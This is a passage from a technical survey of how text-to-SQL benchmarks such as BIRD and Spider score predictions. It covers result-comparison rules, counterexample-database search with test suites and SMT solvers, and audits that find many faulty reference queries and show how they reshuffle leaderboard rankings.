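| Missing column | wrong | wrong | wrong, if the annotator marked it as required |
| Accepted answers | one | one | one or more tables |

Papers disagree about how BIRD compares query results. *ReToolSQL* describes the official procedure as turning each result into an unordered set of tuples, each holding one row's values in sequence, so row order doesn't matter but column order does, as *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) also explains. Renggli and colleagues, however, describe BIRD as ignoring column order, and *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), a paper on one of the strongest BIRD systems, lists a different row order among the reasons for a score of 0. Anyone comparing scores from two papers should check that both used the same evaluation script.

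*Spider 2.0* (2024) requires certain columns of the reference to appear somewhere in the prediction's result. The annotator lists these columns in a setting called `condition_cols`, and another setting, `ignore_order`, controls whether row order matters. One task calls for a detailed report on the year-to-date performance of the "Magnificent 7" stocks but doesn't specify what the report should contain. The reference table has several columns, but the scorer checks only the ticker symbol and the change since January, so a model can add company names or current prices without losing the point.

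An annotator can also store several acceptable answer tables for one task. Spider 2.0 needed this because, according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), each task started with one reference query, and the maintainers kept finding valid queries with different results as more teams submitted answers. The project's page, xlang-ai's *Spider 2.0*, records a repair of the evaluation suite in October 2025, after which the maintainers updated the scores of the affected systems.

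IBM's Text2SQL-Eval toolkit, by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, can score the same predictions under several rules for comparing query results. Its basic execution accuracy requires an exact match and takes `ORDER BY` into account. Its BIRD variant compares results as sets, as the BIRD benchmark does. Its "subset non-empty" accuracy allows extra or missing columns as long as neither result is empty.

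The toolkit's "logic SQL" mode replaces the prediction's `SELECT` clause with the reference's before running the query. Both queries then return the same columns, so any remaining difference comes from the tables, joins, conditions or grouping. This is useful for finding out why a prediction failed, but the query that the toolkit ran may differ from the model's real output.

### One question under four rules

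Suppose the bookshop has five books, including two editions of *Harbour*:

| id | title | saleprice | author_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | Night Train | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | Atlas | 15 | NULL |
| 4 | Harbour | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | Salt Road | 12 | 2 |

A user asks for the titles and prices of all books under 10. Here are the reference and a prediction:

```sql
SELECT title, saleprice FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10
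SELECT id, title, saleprice FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10
```

The reference returns three rows: *Harbour* at 8, *Night Train* at 8, and *Harbour* at 8 again. The prediction returns the same three books with their ids, which distinguish the two editions. Spider's rule marks the prediction wrong because it has three columns and the reference has two. BIRD's script also marks it wrong, because it compares the results as sets, and the reference becomes two pairs while the prediction becomes three triples. The Spider 2.0 rule marks it correct because the title and price columns are both present. The logic mode replaces `id, title, saleprice` with `title, saleprice`, which makes the two queries identical, so the prediction also passes there.

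Other predictions with the same `WHERE` condition get other combinations of verdicts. The logic column assumes a comparison that counts duplicates.

| What the prediction selects | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 | Logic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `id, title, saleprice` | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| `saleprice, title` | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| `title, saleprice`, grouped by both | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
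| `title` | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct |

No two of the four rules agree on every prediction. The grouped query lists *Harbour* once, which may be what the user wanted, but it passes only under BIRD's rule. The query in the last row omits the prices the user asked for but passes in the logic mode, where the scorer supplies the missing column.

A scorer can also give partial credit. *BAPPA* (2025) reports Soft-F1 next to EX on 500 BIRD questions. This is the same kind of score as in component match, applied to the returned values instead of the clauses:

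$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In a simple cell count, the prediction with the extra `id` column has six correct values out of nine (precision 2/3) and includes all the reference's values (recall 1), so its F1 is 0.8. This is better than a score of 0, but it still penalizes an answer that served the user well.

### Correct queries that execution rejects

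Evaluators disagree about the simplest case, an extra column. *Spider 2.0* reports that accepting extra columns cut false negatives significantly without adding false positives. But *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), on a system that answers business questions, counts an extra column as a wrong answer. Both positions are sensible because a person reading a table can skip an extra column, but a program that expects a fixed layout will pick up the wrong number if the model inserts a column before the one it needs.

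Accepting extra columns has a drawback even when a person reads the answer. A `SELECT *` query returns every column, so it will include whatever stored column the reference selects. Sullutrone and colleagues, who accept extra columns, saw a milder version of this problem. Some models answered ambiguous questions by returning the columns for both readings, which matches the reference for either one. The researchers did not count these hedged answers when they checked how often a model served both of the users who might have asked the question.

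A prediction can also fail because it selects a different acceptable column, like the car makers' long names in the first section. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a request for "a list of customers", which ids, names or both could answer. The reference query sometimes returns more than the question mentions. Renggli and colleagues cite a Spider question about the name and location of the oldest painting, for which the reference also returns the year. A prediction with only the two requested columns fails, even under a rule that accepts extra columns in the prediction, unless someone has marked the year as optional. Defog's *open sourcing sqleval* describes an easy way to mark optional columns. The annotator writes `SELECT {id,user_name} FROM users`, and the scorer accepts either column or both.

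Differences in column headings affect the score only with some scorers. *BADGER* lists them as a cause of false negatives, since comparing whole tables for equality treats `revenue` and `total_revenue` as different columns. Scripts that compare only the rows, as BIRD's does, avoid the problem.

Ties are harder to fix, because the reference itself can have several valid results. Suppose the user wants the two cheapest titles from the five-row table:

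```sql
SELECT title FROM book ORDER BY saleprice LIMIT 2
SELECT title FROM book ORDER BY saleprice, title LIMIT 2
```

Three rows cost 8, and `LIMIT 2` has to drop one of them. The prediction breaks ties by title and returns *Harbour* twice. The reference leaves the choice to the database, which may return *Harbour* and *Night Train*. Both results are correct because the question doesn't specify how to break ties, but they contain different rows, so the scorer rejects the prediction even if it ignores row order. A fair scorer would accept any two of the three tied rows, and Renggli and colleagues argue that it should compare the prediction with every result the reference could have produced.

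Questions that expect one answer, like the one about the cheapest book, are more common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) treats both a `MIN` query and a `LIMIT 1` query as correct for a BIRD question about the country with the smallest population, although the two would return different results if countries tied.

Comparing results can still reject correct queries because of rounding. *BADGER* notes that BIRD's rule makes no allowance for small numerical differences, so a query that rounds an average to make it easier to read is marked wrong.

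### The 2023 rewriting experiment

Pourreza and Rafiei measured how much the treatment of ties matters by scoring the benchmarks' own reference queries as if they were predictions. They first counted the development-set references whose results could depend on how the database breaks a tie. They found 234 in Spider (23%), 321 in BIRD (21%) and 128 in Spider-DK (24%), a variant of Spider that requires more background knowledge. Most of these queries used `LIMIT 1`.

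Pourreza and Rafiei then rewrote the queries that had a clear mechanical fix. They replaced `LIMIT 1` with a subquery using `MIN` or `MAX`, which returns every tied row, as in the cheapest-book example in the first section. They also corrected queries whose `GROUP BY` left out a column. SQLite, the database system these benchmarks use, lets a query group authors by name while also selecting their ids. If two authors are called Okafor, the query returns one row with one of the two ids. Adding the missing column to `GROUP BY` gives each author a row. They left queries with `LIMIT 2` or more alone because those had no simple rewrite.

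The rewriting changed 16% to 20% of the references. Pourreza and Rafiei scored the full development sets, with changed and unchanged queries together, against the originals:

| Benchmark | References changed | EX against the originals | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 206 (about 20%) | 92.3% | 81.6% |
| Spider-DK | 112 (about 20%) | 95% | 83.9% |
| BIRD | 252 (16%) | 96.87% | not reported |

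Only rewritten queries fail this comparison, because the unchanged ones match themselves. On Spider, the 7.7% that fail are about 80 of the 206 rewritten queries, or roughly two in five. On BIRD, 48 of the 252 rewritten queries fail, about one in five. Exact set match rejected about 190 of the 206 on Spider.

Pourreza and Rafiei hypothesize that execution accepted most of the rewritten queries because the test data contain few ties. As evidence, they give two queries about the stadium with the highest average, one using `MAX` and the other `LIMIT 1`, that Spider's script had marked as a match. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't count how many of the accepted queries had no tie in the data. For Spider, they used a scorer that runs each query on a collection of databases, so it had more chances to expose differences in how queries handle ties. This may partly explain why scores fell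 more on Spider than on BIRD.

Pourreza and Rafiei interpret the scores as a loose upper limit on what a perfect model could achieve, but this limit applies only to a model that always returns all tied rows. A model that copies the annotators' `LIMIT 1` would lose no points, even when the question calls for every tied row. The experiment also leaves out false negatives from column choice and misread questions. Detecting those required human evaluation, which a later section covers.

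### Wrong queries that pass

The shortage of ties protects correct queries from rejection, but it also protects wrong ones. Suppose the user asks for Okafor's books under 10, and the prediction forgets the price:

```sql
SELECT title FROM book WHERE author_id = 1 AND saleprice < 10
SELECT title FROM book WHERE author_id = 1
```

In the five-row table both of Okafor's books cost 8, so both queries return *Harbour* twice and every comparison rule in this section marks the prediction correct. If the shop adds an Okafor book at 20, the prediction will return it too, and the results will no longer match. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure with a missing salary condition. Pourreza and Rafiei found it in Spider, where a query that left out the condition that the pet is a dog returned the same answer as one that included it.

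Stricter comparison can't catch this error, because the two results are identical. The error is more likely with small test databases, as Dave and colleagues note, and with questions that have short answers. Two unrelated queries can easily both return the number 3, but they will hardly ever return the same table of 200 names and amounts. To catch the missing price condition, the scorer needs a database in which Okafor has an expensive book.

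## Searching for databases that separate two queries

Annotators can't foresee every mistake a model might make and add a row like Okafor's expensive book to catch each one, but a program can search for a database on which the prediction and the reference return different results. Such a search can show that two queries differ, but it can't always show that they are equivalent.

### Why no program can settle every pair

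The reason is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. As *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) states it, no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it has a finite model. A first-order sentence is a statement built from "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", such as "every author has a book, and no two books have the same price". A finite model is a finite database in which the sentence is true.

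*Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) translates these sentences into SQL queries, using `EXCEPT` for "not". Each query returns rows if and only if its sentence is true. It is equivalent to a query ending in `WHERE 1 = 0`, which never returns rows, exactly when no database makes the sentence true. A program that could decide equivalence for every pair of queries could therefore decide whether any database makes a given sentence true, which Trakhtenbrot showed no program can do.

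Showing that two queries differ is easier than proving them equivalent, because one counterexample database is enough. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, rely on this in their tool. *SeQLean* (2026) describes QED, a tool that tries to prove equivalence instead. Its proofs hold for databases of any size, but it handles only a defined part of SQL. An and Rigger left QED out of their comparison because it doesn't support foreign keys, which almost all of their benchmarks contain. Most work on scoring has focused on finding counterexamples.

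### Distilled test suites

In 2020 Zhong and colleagues (Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein, not the team behind WikiSQL) built such databases for Spider. They couldn't know which queries models would write, so they used small edits of the reference as stand-ins for model errors:

1. Make variants of the reference by changing one thing at a time: shift a number by 1, alter a string, swap a comparison operator or a column, or drop part of the query. Spider's references had 94 variants on average.
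2. Fill a database with random data that respects the column types and foreign keys. Mix in the constants from the reference and values close to them, because random numbers alone would almost never land near a threshold such as 10.
3. Keep the database if it separates the reference from a variant that none of the earlier ones could separate. Otherwise throw it away. Repeat this for 1,000 random databases.
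4. Run each prediction on all the databases that remain, and accept it only if its result matches the reference's every time.

If step 2 produces three books (A by Okafor at 9, B by Okafor at 10, and C by Lindt at 9), the reference that looks up Okafor's books under 10 returns A.

| Condition in the variant | Result | Separated from the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| `author_id = 1` | A, B | yes |
| `saleprice < 10` | A, C | yes |
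| `author_id = 1 AND saleprice <= 10` | A, B | yes |
| `author_id = 1 AND saleprice < 9` | nothing | yes |
| `author_id = 1 AND saleprice != 10` | A | no |

The last variant still gives the same result as the reference query because Okafor has no book priced above 10. The program keeps this database and draws more until one contains such a book. A model's query that omits the price condition will then fail.

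For Spider's 1,034 development questions, the search took about a week on 16 processors and kept an average of 42 databases per reference. Spider's own database did not separate 5% of the variants from the reference, and less than 1% remained unseparated after 1,000 random databases. Most of these were equivalent to the reference. In a query that groups rows, for example, a count is never zero, so `COUNT(*) != 1` means the same as `COUNT(*) > 1`. Separating the others requires an unlikely coincidence in the data. For instance, "younger than the average dog" and "no older than the average dog" differ only if some dog has exactly the average age.

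Zhong and colleagues then scored 21 submissions to Spider's leaderboard. Tao Yu shared the predictions only after Ruiqi Zhong had finished the suites, so the predictions could not influence the suites. To compare the suites fairly with exact set match (ESM), the researchers ignored column order, let the scorer substitute the reference's constants, and repaired the ESM script so that it checked join conditions. They checked by hand 100 random predictions that ESM had rejected and the suites had accepted, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference. This is good evidence that the suites are right when they accept a prediction that ESM rejects, but it doesn't cover wrong predictions that both methods accepted.

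The average false negative rate of about 2.5% given earlier for ESM was measured against the suites. The rate was 8.1% for the worst-affected submission, which had a true accuracy of about 61% but which ESM ranked below five weaker submissions. On the questions that Spider labels "hard", the average rate was 4.4% and the maximum 12.1%. Comparing results on a single database instead led to non-equivalent queries being accepted on 6.5% of questions.

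The suites are still in use. *Certified Against Which Oracle* (2026) made 832 small edits to Spider references, each of which changed the result on at least one database in the suite. On Spider's own database, 7.0% of the edited queries still returned the same result as the reference. The paper also collected 688 pairs of different questions on the same schema whose references returned identical results on Spider's database. Only 3 of those pairs still matched on every database in the suite.

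This method's main weakness is that every variant comes from the reference, so the data test the reference's conditions but may miss conditions that a model adds. A prediction that adds `AND title != 'Persuasion'` passes unless a random title is *Persuasion*. Zhong and colleagues had never seen a model make this mistake, but they advised checking again later because developers would start to optimise for the metric.

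### Letting a solver construct the database

A program can also start from both queries and calculate a database on which they disagree. *VeriEQL* (2024) is a checker of this kind, and Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, extended it into a scorer for text-to-SQL. The method is bounded verification. It asks whether the two queries agree on every valid database whose tables have at most $K$ rows, and it works as follows:

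1. Start with one row per table, and put variables in the cells instead of values.
2. Write a formula that combines the schema's rules, what each query returns for those variables, and the requirement that the two results differ.
3. Give the formula to an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories). This is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.
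4. If there are none, the queries agree on every database of that size. Add a row per table and try again, up to $K$ rows.
5. If the solver finds values, put them in a real database and run both queries in SQLite. Reject the prediction only if the results really differ.

Klopfenstein and colleagues illustrate the formula with a table `R` that has the columns `id` and `dob`, and two queries that differ in one number:

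```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2
```

With $K = 1$, the table's only row is $t_1 = [x_1, x_2]$, where $x_1$ is the `id`. The first query returns at most one row, $t_2 = [x_3]$, and the second at most one row, $t_3 = [x_4]$. The expression $Del(t)$ means that row $t$ isn't in the result. The solver gets three conditions, all of which must hold:

$$(x_1 > 1 \to x_3 = x_1 \wedge \neg Del(t_2)) \;\wedge\; (x_1 \le 1 \to Del(t_2))$$

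$$(x_1 > 2 \to x_4 = x_1 \wedge \neg Del(t_3)) \;\wedge\; (x_1 \le 2 \to Del(t_3))$$

$$t_2 \neq t_3$$

The first line encodes the first query, whose result contains the `id` if it is above 1 and is empty otherwise. The second line encodes the second query in the same way. If $x_1$ is 1 or less, both results are empty, and if it is 3 or more, both contain the same `id`. The results differ only when $x_1 = 2$, so the solver returns 2, and the counterexample database is a table with a single row whose `id` is 2. If the second query had been `id >= 2`, no integer would satisfy all three conditions, and the solver would have proved that the queries agree on every one-row table.

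The rerun in SQLite matters because the formula only approximates a real engine's behavior, especially when `ORDER BY` involves ties or `NULL` values. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples held up in SQLite. Without the rerun, the rest would have counted as evidence against correct predictions.

Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose the user wants authors with more than five books and the model writes `HAVING COUNT(*) > 6`. The results differ only if some author has exactly six books, which takes six rows, so a search with $K = 5$ accepts the wrong query. Klopfenstein and colleagues tried bounds from 1 to 7 on one system and gained little after 3. But *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) reports that a fifth of the pairs that passed VeriEQL's search in one set of tests were not equivalent, and two of them needed counterexamples with over a thousand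 rows.

The same paper shows that an empty search can be a proof for simple queries, those that only join tables and match values. If two such queries $Q$ and $Q'$ are not equivalent, they already disagree on some database with at most

$$2^w \cdot \max(|Q|, |Q'|)$$

rows. Here $|Q|$ is the number of times the query uses a table, and $w$ is the largest number of columns in any one of those uses that affect how many copies of a row come out. A search that reaches this size without finding a counterexample has proved the queries equivalent. The result extends to some queries with comparisons such as `<`, but not to all of SQL.

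### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues collected ten text-to-SQL systems' predictions for 1,533 questions from BIRD's development set. They searched for counterexamples only to predictions that BIRD's script had accepted, so a system's score could only fall. They kept BIRD's rule of comparing results as sets and set $K$ to 5. They also excluded counterexamples in which one query returns `NULL` and the other returns nothing, as happens with `MAX` and `LIMIT 1` on an empty table. The last column adds cross-checking, which tries each counterexample on the other systems' predictions for the same question.

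| System | Execution accuracy on BIRD's database | SpotIt | SpotIt with cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32% | 58.80% | 57.82% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 59.84% | 59.13% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 55.87% | 55.02% |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 59.45% | 59.00% |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17% | 58.54% | 57.95% |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 56.58% | 55.80% |
| OmniSQL | 66.88% | 54.69% | 54.04% |
| GSR | 66.49% | 54.56% | 53.72% |
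| CHESS | 63.62% | 52.87% | 52.35% |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43% | 51.37% | 50.98% |

SpotIt lowered the scores by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and by 10.2 to 14.3 points with cross-checking. The larger CSC-SQL model dropped from first place to fourth and Alpha-SQL from third to sixth, though the new top four are within 1.3 points of one another. Finding a counterexample took less than four seconds on average for every system.

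### Most of the mismatches came from the references

By these numbers, BIRD's leaderboard seems to overstate the systems' accuracy by more than ten points. Klopfenstein and colleagues then looked for the cause of each mismatch in a random sample of 50 counterexamples for the larger CSC-SQL model. The prediction was wrong in 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. The only other cause in their breakdown was a faulty reference, which leaves 64%.

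One BIRD question requires finding the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where `-` and `+-` are the normal values. The reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the lone string `'+-'` as false, so the query excludes patients with `-` but keeps those with `+-`. The predicted query correctly excludes both. The two queries return the same birthday on BIRD's database, so the prediction passes. When SpotIt constructs a database containing a patient with `+-`, the queries return different results and the correct prediction fails.

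For the cheapest-book question, too, a search for counterexamples will soon produce two books tied for the lowest price and reject the query that answers the user, because the reference returns only one of them. The earlier test data didn't reveal the mistakes in either the reference or the models' queries. A stricter test exposes both but counts them all as the model's mistakes.

SpotIt took 12.5 points off the CSC-SQL model's score, or about 190 predictions. If the sample is typical, roughly 50 of these were wrong predictions that had passed on BIRD's database, which accounts for a little over 3 points. The other 9 points came from faulty references and ambiguous questions. Not all of those predictions are correct, since a prediction can differ from a bad reference and still be wrong. The sample is also small, and wrong predictions that had passed on BIRD's database could plausibly account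 for anywhere between 16% and 40% of the drop, but even at 40%, most of it would come from faulty references and ambiguous questions.

The pattern is stronger where all the systems agree. On 36 questions, all ten predictions passed on BIRD's database but failed with SpotIt and cross-checking. Klopfenstein and colleagues found faulty references in 31 of these cases, ambiguous questions in 3 and real errors by the systems in only 2. They suspect that faulty references also explain many failures on BIRD's ordinary test. Of the questions that the CSC-SQL model got wrong on that test, 294 were also missed by at least eight of the other nine systems. If most of those references are faulty, even a perfect system couldn't score much above 80%. But the researchers didn't inspect the 294 questions, and ten systems can misunderstand a question in the same way.

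### Counterexamples that could never occur

A solver can return any values that satisfy the formula, including strange ones. For example, one BIRD question asks for a football team's average build-up speed. The predicted query uses `AVG`, which skips missing values, while the reference query divides the sum by the number of rows. SpotIt found that the two queries return different results for a team with one speed of −2 and one missing speed, although BIRD's data contain no missing speeds.

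Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, added rules mined from the benchmark's data, such as "this column is never empty" or "this column has one of these four values". The earlier paper uses the name SpotIt+ for cross-checking. A language model reviewed 6,264 candidate rules and kept 1,916. With these rules, the larger CSC-SQL model scores 63.43%, compared with 60.10% in their own run without them. Across the ten systems, scores are 6.1 to 8.8 points below BIRD's official scores with the rules, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 points below without them.

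The review matters because rules inferred from data can be too narrow. In one BIRD question, average income must exceed 8,000, but the reference query also accepts exactly 8,000. Incomes in the database start at 8,110, so a rule based on that range would make the two queries look equivalent. The language model relaxed the rule, and the search then found a database that separates the queries, with a district at exactly 8,000. The reference was wrong in this case too, so the better rule led to a correct prediction being marked wrong.

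*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates databases from the steps a query goes through, such as a join where a row finds a match and one where it doesn't. The user decides whether a column may contain `NULL` and whether duplicates count. In one example, a count of school names differs from a count of school codes only if a name is missing. *SynSQL* (2026), which also scores BIRD predictions on synthetic databases, reports that accuracy falls by 6–9% and that rankings stay largely stable.

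### Queries the solver can't handle

Bounded verification covers only the SQL that someone has translated into formulas. Klopfenstein and colleagues added dates and strings to VeriEQL, which raised its coverage of the BIRD predictions from about 85% to between 94% and 97%. The extended version still can't handle window functions, which compute a value such as a rank across related rows, or queries that refer to themselves. When a query is unsupported or the solver runs out of time, SpotIt finds no counterexample, so the prediction still counts as correct.

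This leniency toward queries SpotIt cannot check matters more on Spider 2.0, where queries are longer. On its 135 SQLite questions, GPT-5 scored 42.2% by execution and 36.3% with SpotIt, while OmniSQL fell from 34.1% to 22.2%. But SpotIt could check only 50.9% of GPT-5's accepted predictions and 60.9% of OmniSQL's. More than half of the unsupported queries used window functions. Of GPT-5's 57 accepted predictions, 28 therefore still counted as correct without a search for a counterexample, so its smaller drop is weak evidence that its SQL was better.

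The solver can also miss a difference because its model of SQL is wrong, and rerunning in SQLite can't catch this because there is no counterexample to run. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL treats `AVG(age)` and `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` as equivalent. For two people aged 20 and 21, SQLite returns 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second, because it drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both.

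SQLWitness returns to random data and does not model SQL. It starts with a few values, such as 0, 1 and `NULL` for whole numbers, and adds the constants from *both* queries along with their neighbouring values. It then fills small tables from this pool and runs the queries on the real engine. Because the pool includes the prediction's constants, an extra condition like `title != 'Persuasion'` no longer goes undetected. In its developers' tests, SQLWitness handled all 26,665 query pairs at 0.12 seconds each. It separated more than 91% of the pairs that VeriEQL and ParSEval separated on Spider and BIRD, and many that they missed.

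SQLWitness can't prove equivalence, and it misses differences that appear only with values outside its pool. The pool contains no negative numbers, so it can't distinguish `ORDER BY longitude` from `ORDER BY ABS(longitude)`. It also counts two queries as different whenever the engine breaks a tie differently for each, so a scorer that relied on SQLWitness alone would still reject some correct predictions.

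## Wrong references and questions with several right answers

Most of the mismatches that SpotIt exposed on BIRD came from faulty references, and a better search for databases on which the two queries give different results would only expose more of them. Every method described so far compares the prediction with the reference, so none can help when the reference doesn't answer the question or gives only one of several correct answers.

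Some references are wrong, as two examples from *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) show. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. BIRD's hint equates those grades with "K-12", and the reference sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten pupils the user didn't ask about. In Spider 2.0, a question asks about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for building a point expects the longitude first, but the annotator put the latitude first, so the reference looks up a spot in north-western Ukraine.

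Another BIRD question is "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" The database stores an average reading score for each school, so the user may want the district that contains the highest-scoring school or the district whose schools score highest on average. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) lists it as a question with two readings. The reference query computes the first, so a model that computes the second gets no credit.

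It can be hard to tell a wrong reference from a question with several right answers. One question in BIRD is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with the partner bank AB. The reference query counts every matching row and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues treat the question as ambiguous because no word such as "distinct" specifies which count is meant, but most people who asked it would consider 2,260 wrong.

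### The 2023 human evaluation

Pourreza and Rafiei ran two systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions: DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, and T5-large with PICARD, a smaller fine-tuned model. Both systems failed on 102 questions when scored by execution. For each of these, two annotators read both predictions and the reference without knowing which was which, and marked every query that answered the question. They could build databases to test a query. When their labels differed, each read the other's explanation and could change their own label. They still disagreed on four questions.

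| Source of the query | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 81.6% |
| T5-large with PICARD | 25.5% |
| Spider's reference | 67.3% |

These percentages correspond to 80, 25 and 66 out of 98, so the calculation apparently leaves out the four disputed questions. If 80 of DIN-SQL's queries and 66 of the references are right, both are right on at least 48 of the 98 questions. Their results differ, so those questions have more than one acceptable answer. DIN-SQL was right and the reference was wrong on 14 to 32 questions. For DIN-SQL on Spider, questions with several right answers therefore caused more false negatives than wrong references did.

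There are reasons to read the 81.6% cautiously. The annotators wrote the paper and had also built DIN-SQL. They judged blind, but they could have recognised GPT-4's habits in SQL. The paper's introduction gives 87% for DIN-SQL, the figure quoted in the first section, without explaining the difference. The sample also contains only questions that two very different systems failed, where bad references are most likely to turn up. The share of wrong references there is therefore a poor estimate of the share in Spider as a whole.

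The fine-tuned model did badly partly because it had learned from the same annotators. Its mistakes with `LIMIT`, `GROUP BY` and subqueries on non-unique columns closely matched those in the references.

### The January 2026 audit

Jin and Zhu checked the references themselves, in three steps:

1. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model receives the question, the reference and the schema. It runs small test queries on the database, for up to 30 rounds, and reports whether the reference is correct and whether the question is ambiguous.
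2. Two of the researchers independently check every example that the agent flagged. If they disagree, all four researchers discuss it.
3. The researchers look for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also add errors that SQL experts from the Arcwise team had already reported.

On BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the development set with 498 distinct questions, the agent flagged 274 examples and the researchers confirmed 228. The third step brought the total to 263, or 52.8%. For Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 that runs entirely on Snowflake, only 121 of the 547 references were public. The agent flagged 79 of those, the researchers confirmed 70, and the final count was 76, or 62.8% of the public references. The researchers used the references as of August 2025, and the Spider 2.0 team updated them that October, so the 62.8% figure may no longer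 hold.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL contradicts the question | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the boundary values, but `BETWEEN` includes them |
| SQL misunderstands the data or schema | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also counts the rows for districts |
| Wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 | A patient's age is the difference between two years, ignoring the birthday |
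| Ambiguous question or unstated output format | 78 | 18 | The answer must have its quotation marks removed, which the question never mentions |

An example can have several errors, so the columns add up to more than 263 and 76.

### What counts as an error

The last row of the table makes the headline error rates hard to interpret, because a reference that follows one of two valid readings isn't wrong, although scoring against it alone will reject good answers. Jin and Zhu don't report how many examples had ambiguity as their only problem, but their counts imply that if ambiguity weren't counted as an error, the rate would be between 37% and 52% for BIRD Mini-Dev and between 48% and 63% for Spider 2.0-Snow.

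A wrong reference doesn't always produce a wrong score, so an audit's error rate is not a false negative rate. For example, if no value in the data falls on the boundary, the query with `BETWEEN` returns the right rows.

Other audits of BIRD have found quite different error rates. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) found wrong annotations in 68 of 200 random questions from the development set, or 34%. Two PhD students reviewed each question, and two professors settled their disagreements. The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025 after its own expert review, but 47 of the 68 errors remained. *MCI-SQL* (2026), which presents a text-to-SQL method, separately corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions, or 27%. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier audits of the same set that found 6.9% and 50.1%, and attribute the spread to differences in method and definition.

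Studies differ on whether mishandled ties make a reference wrong or the question ambiguous. When a reference uses `LIMIT 1` and drops tied rows, Zhou and colleagues classify it as incorrect SQL, while Xu and colleagues consider both answers valid. *ARCS*, a benchmark of ambiguous questions (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), treats ties as a convention that a benchmark should state once for all its questions. Among 166 confirmed errors in a larger set that Zhou and colleagues assembled, only 14 are classified as ambiguity, but 71 involve a correction to `LIMIT` or `DISTINCT`. Another team could have labelled many of those 71 as ambiguous.

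To estimate the rate for a whole benchmark, Zhou and colleagues used an automatic checker based on four language models and corrected for its mistakes. On the November 2025 version of BIRD, the checker flagged 37.2% of the questions. In a hand-checked sample it had caught 86% of the bad annotations and wrongly flagged 9% of the good ones, which gives

$$\frac{0.372 - 0.09}{0.86 - 0.09} \approx 0.37$$

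The same calculation gives about 27% for Spider's development set. The uncertainty is roughly six points either way for both.

### What bad references do to a ranking

Jin and Zhu also measured the effect on scores. They drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them, changing the SQL in 41, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. For six, they added rows to the database so that wrong queries would fail. One of the 48 asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text and the reference sorts them that way, so 11:00 comes before 2:00. The error didn't show up in the original data, so they inserted a lap of 11:00.365. They also reworded the question because it hadn't specified the year of the race or whether to return a name or an id.

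They then ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from 7th place to a tie for 1st with GenaSQL. Contextual-SQL fell from 1st to 7th. GSR's score rose slightly, but it fell from 4th to 13th because other systems gained more.

Only part of CHESS's improvement comes from removing false negatives. Corrections turned 26 of its answers from wrong to right. In 12 of those cases the researchers had changed only the reference, and 11 of CHESS's 12 original queries already matched the corrected reference, so they were clear false negatives. In five of the 12 cases, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. In the other 14 cases the question or the hint had changed as well, so CHESS was answering a clearer question.

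The fine-tuned system SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. It lost two of the questions that CHESS gained, because it and the annotators had left out the same `DISTINCT`.

Jin and Zhu compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (0.85), so the sample was a reasonable stand-in. After the corrections, the ranking on those 100 questions agreed only weakly with the earlier one (0.32). The ranking after correcting only the SQL correlated at 0.59 with the fully corrected one, so rewriting the questions also changed the ranking considerably.

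With only a hundred questions, each is worth a full point, and several systems can be within a few points of one another, so a modest change in score can move a system many places. A correlation of 0.32 across 16 systems is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.23), but it doesn't rule out fairly strong agreement either. CHESS's gain is much stronger evidence than any one system's position in the new ranking.

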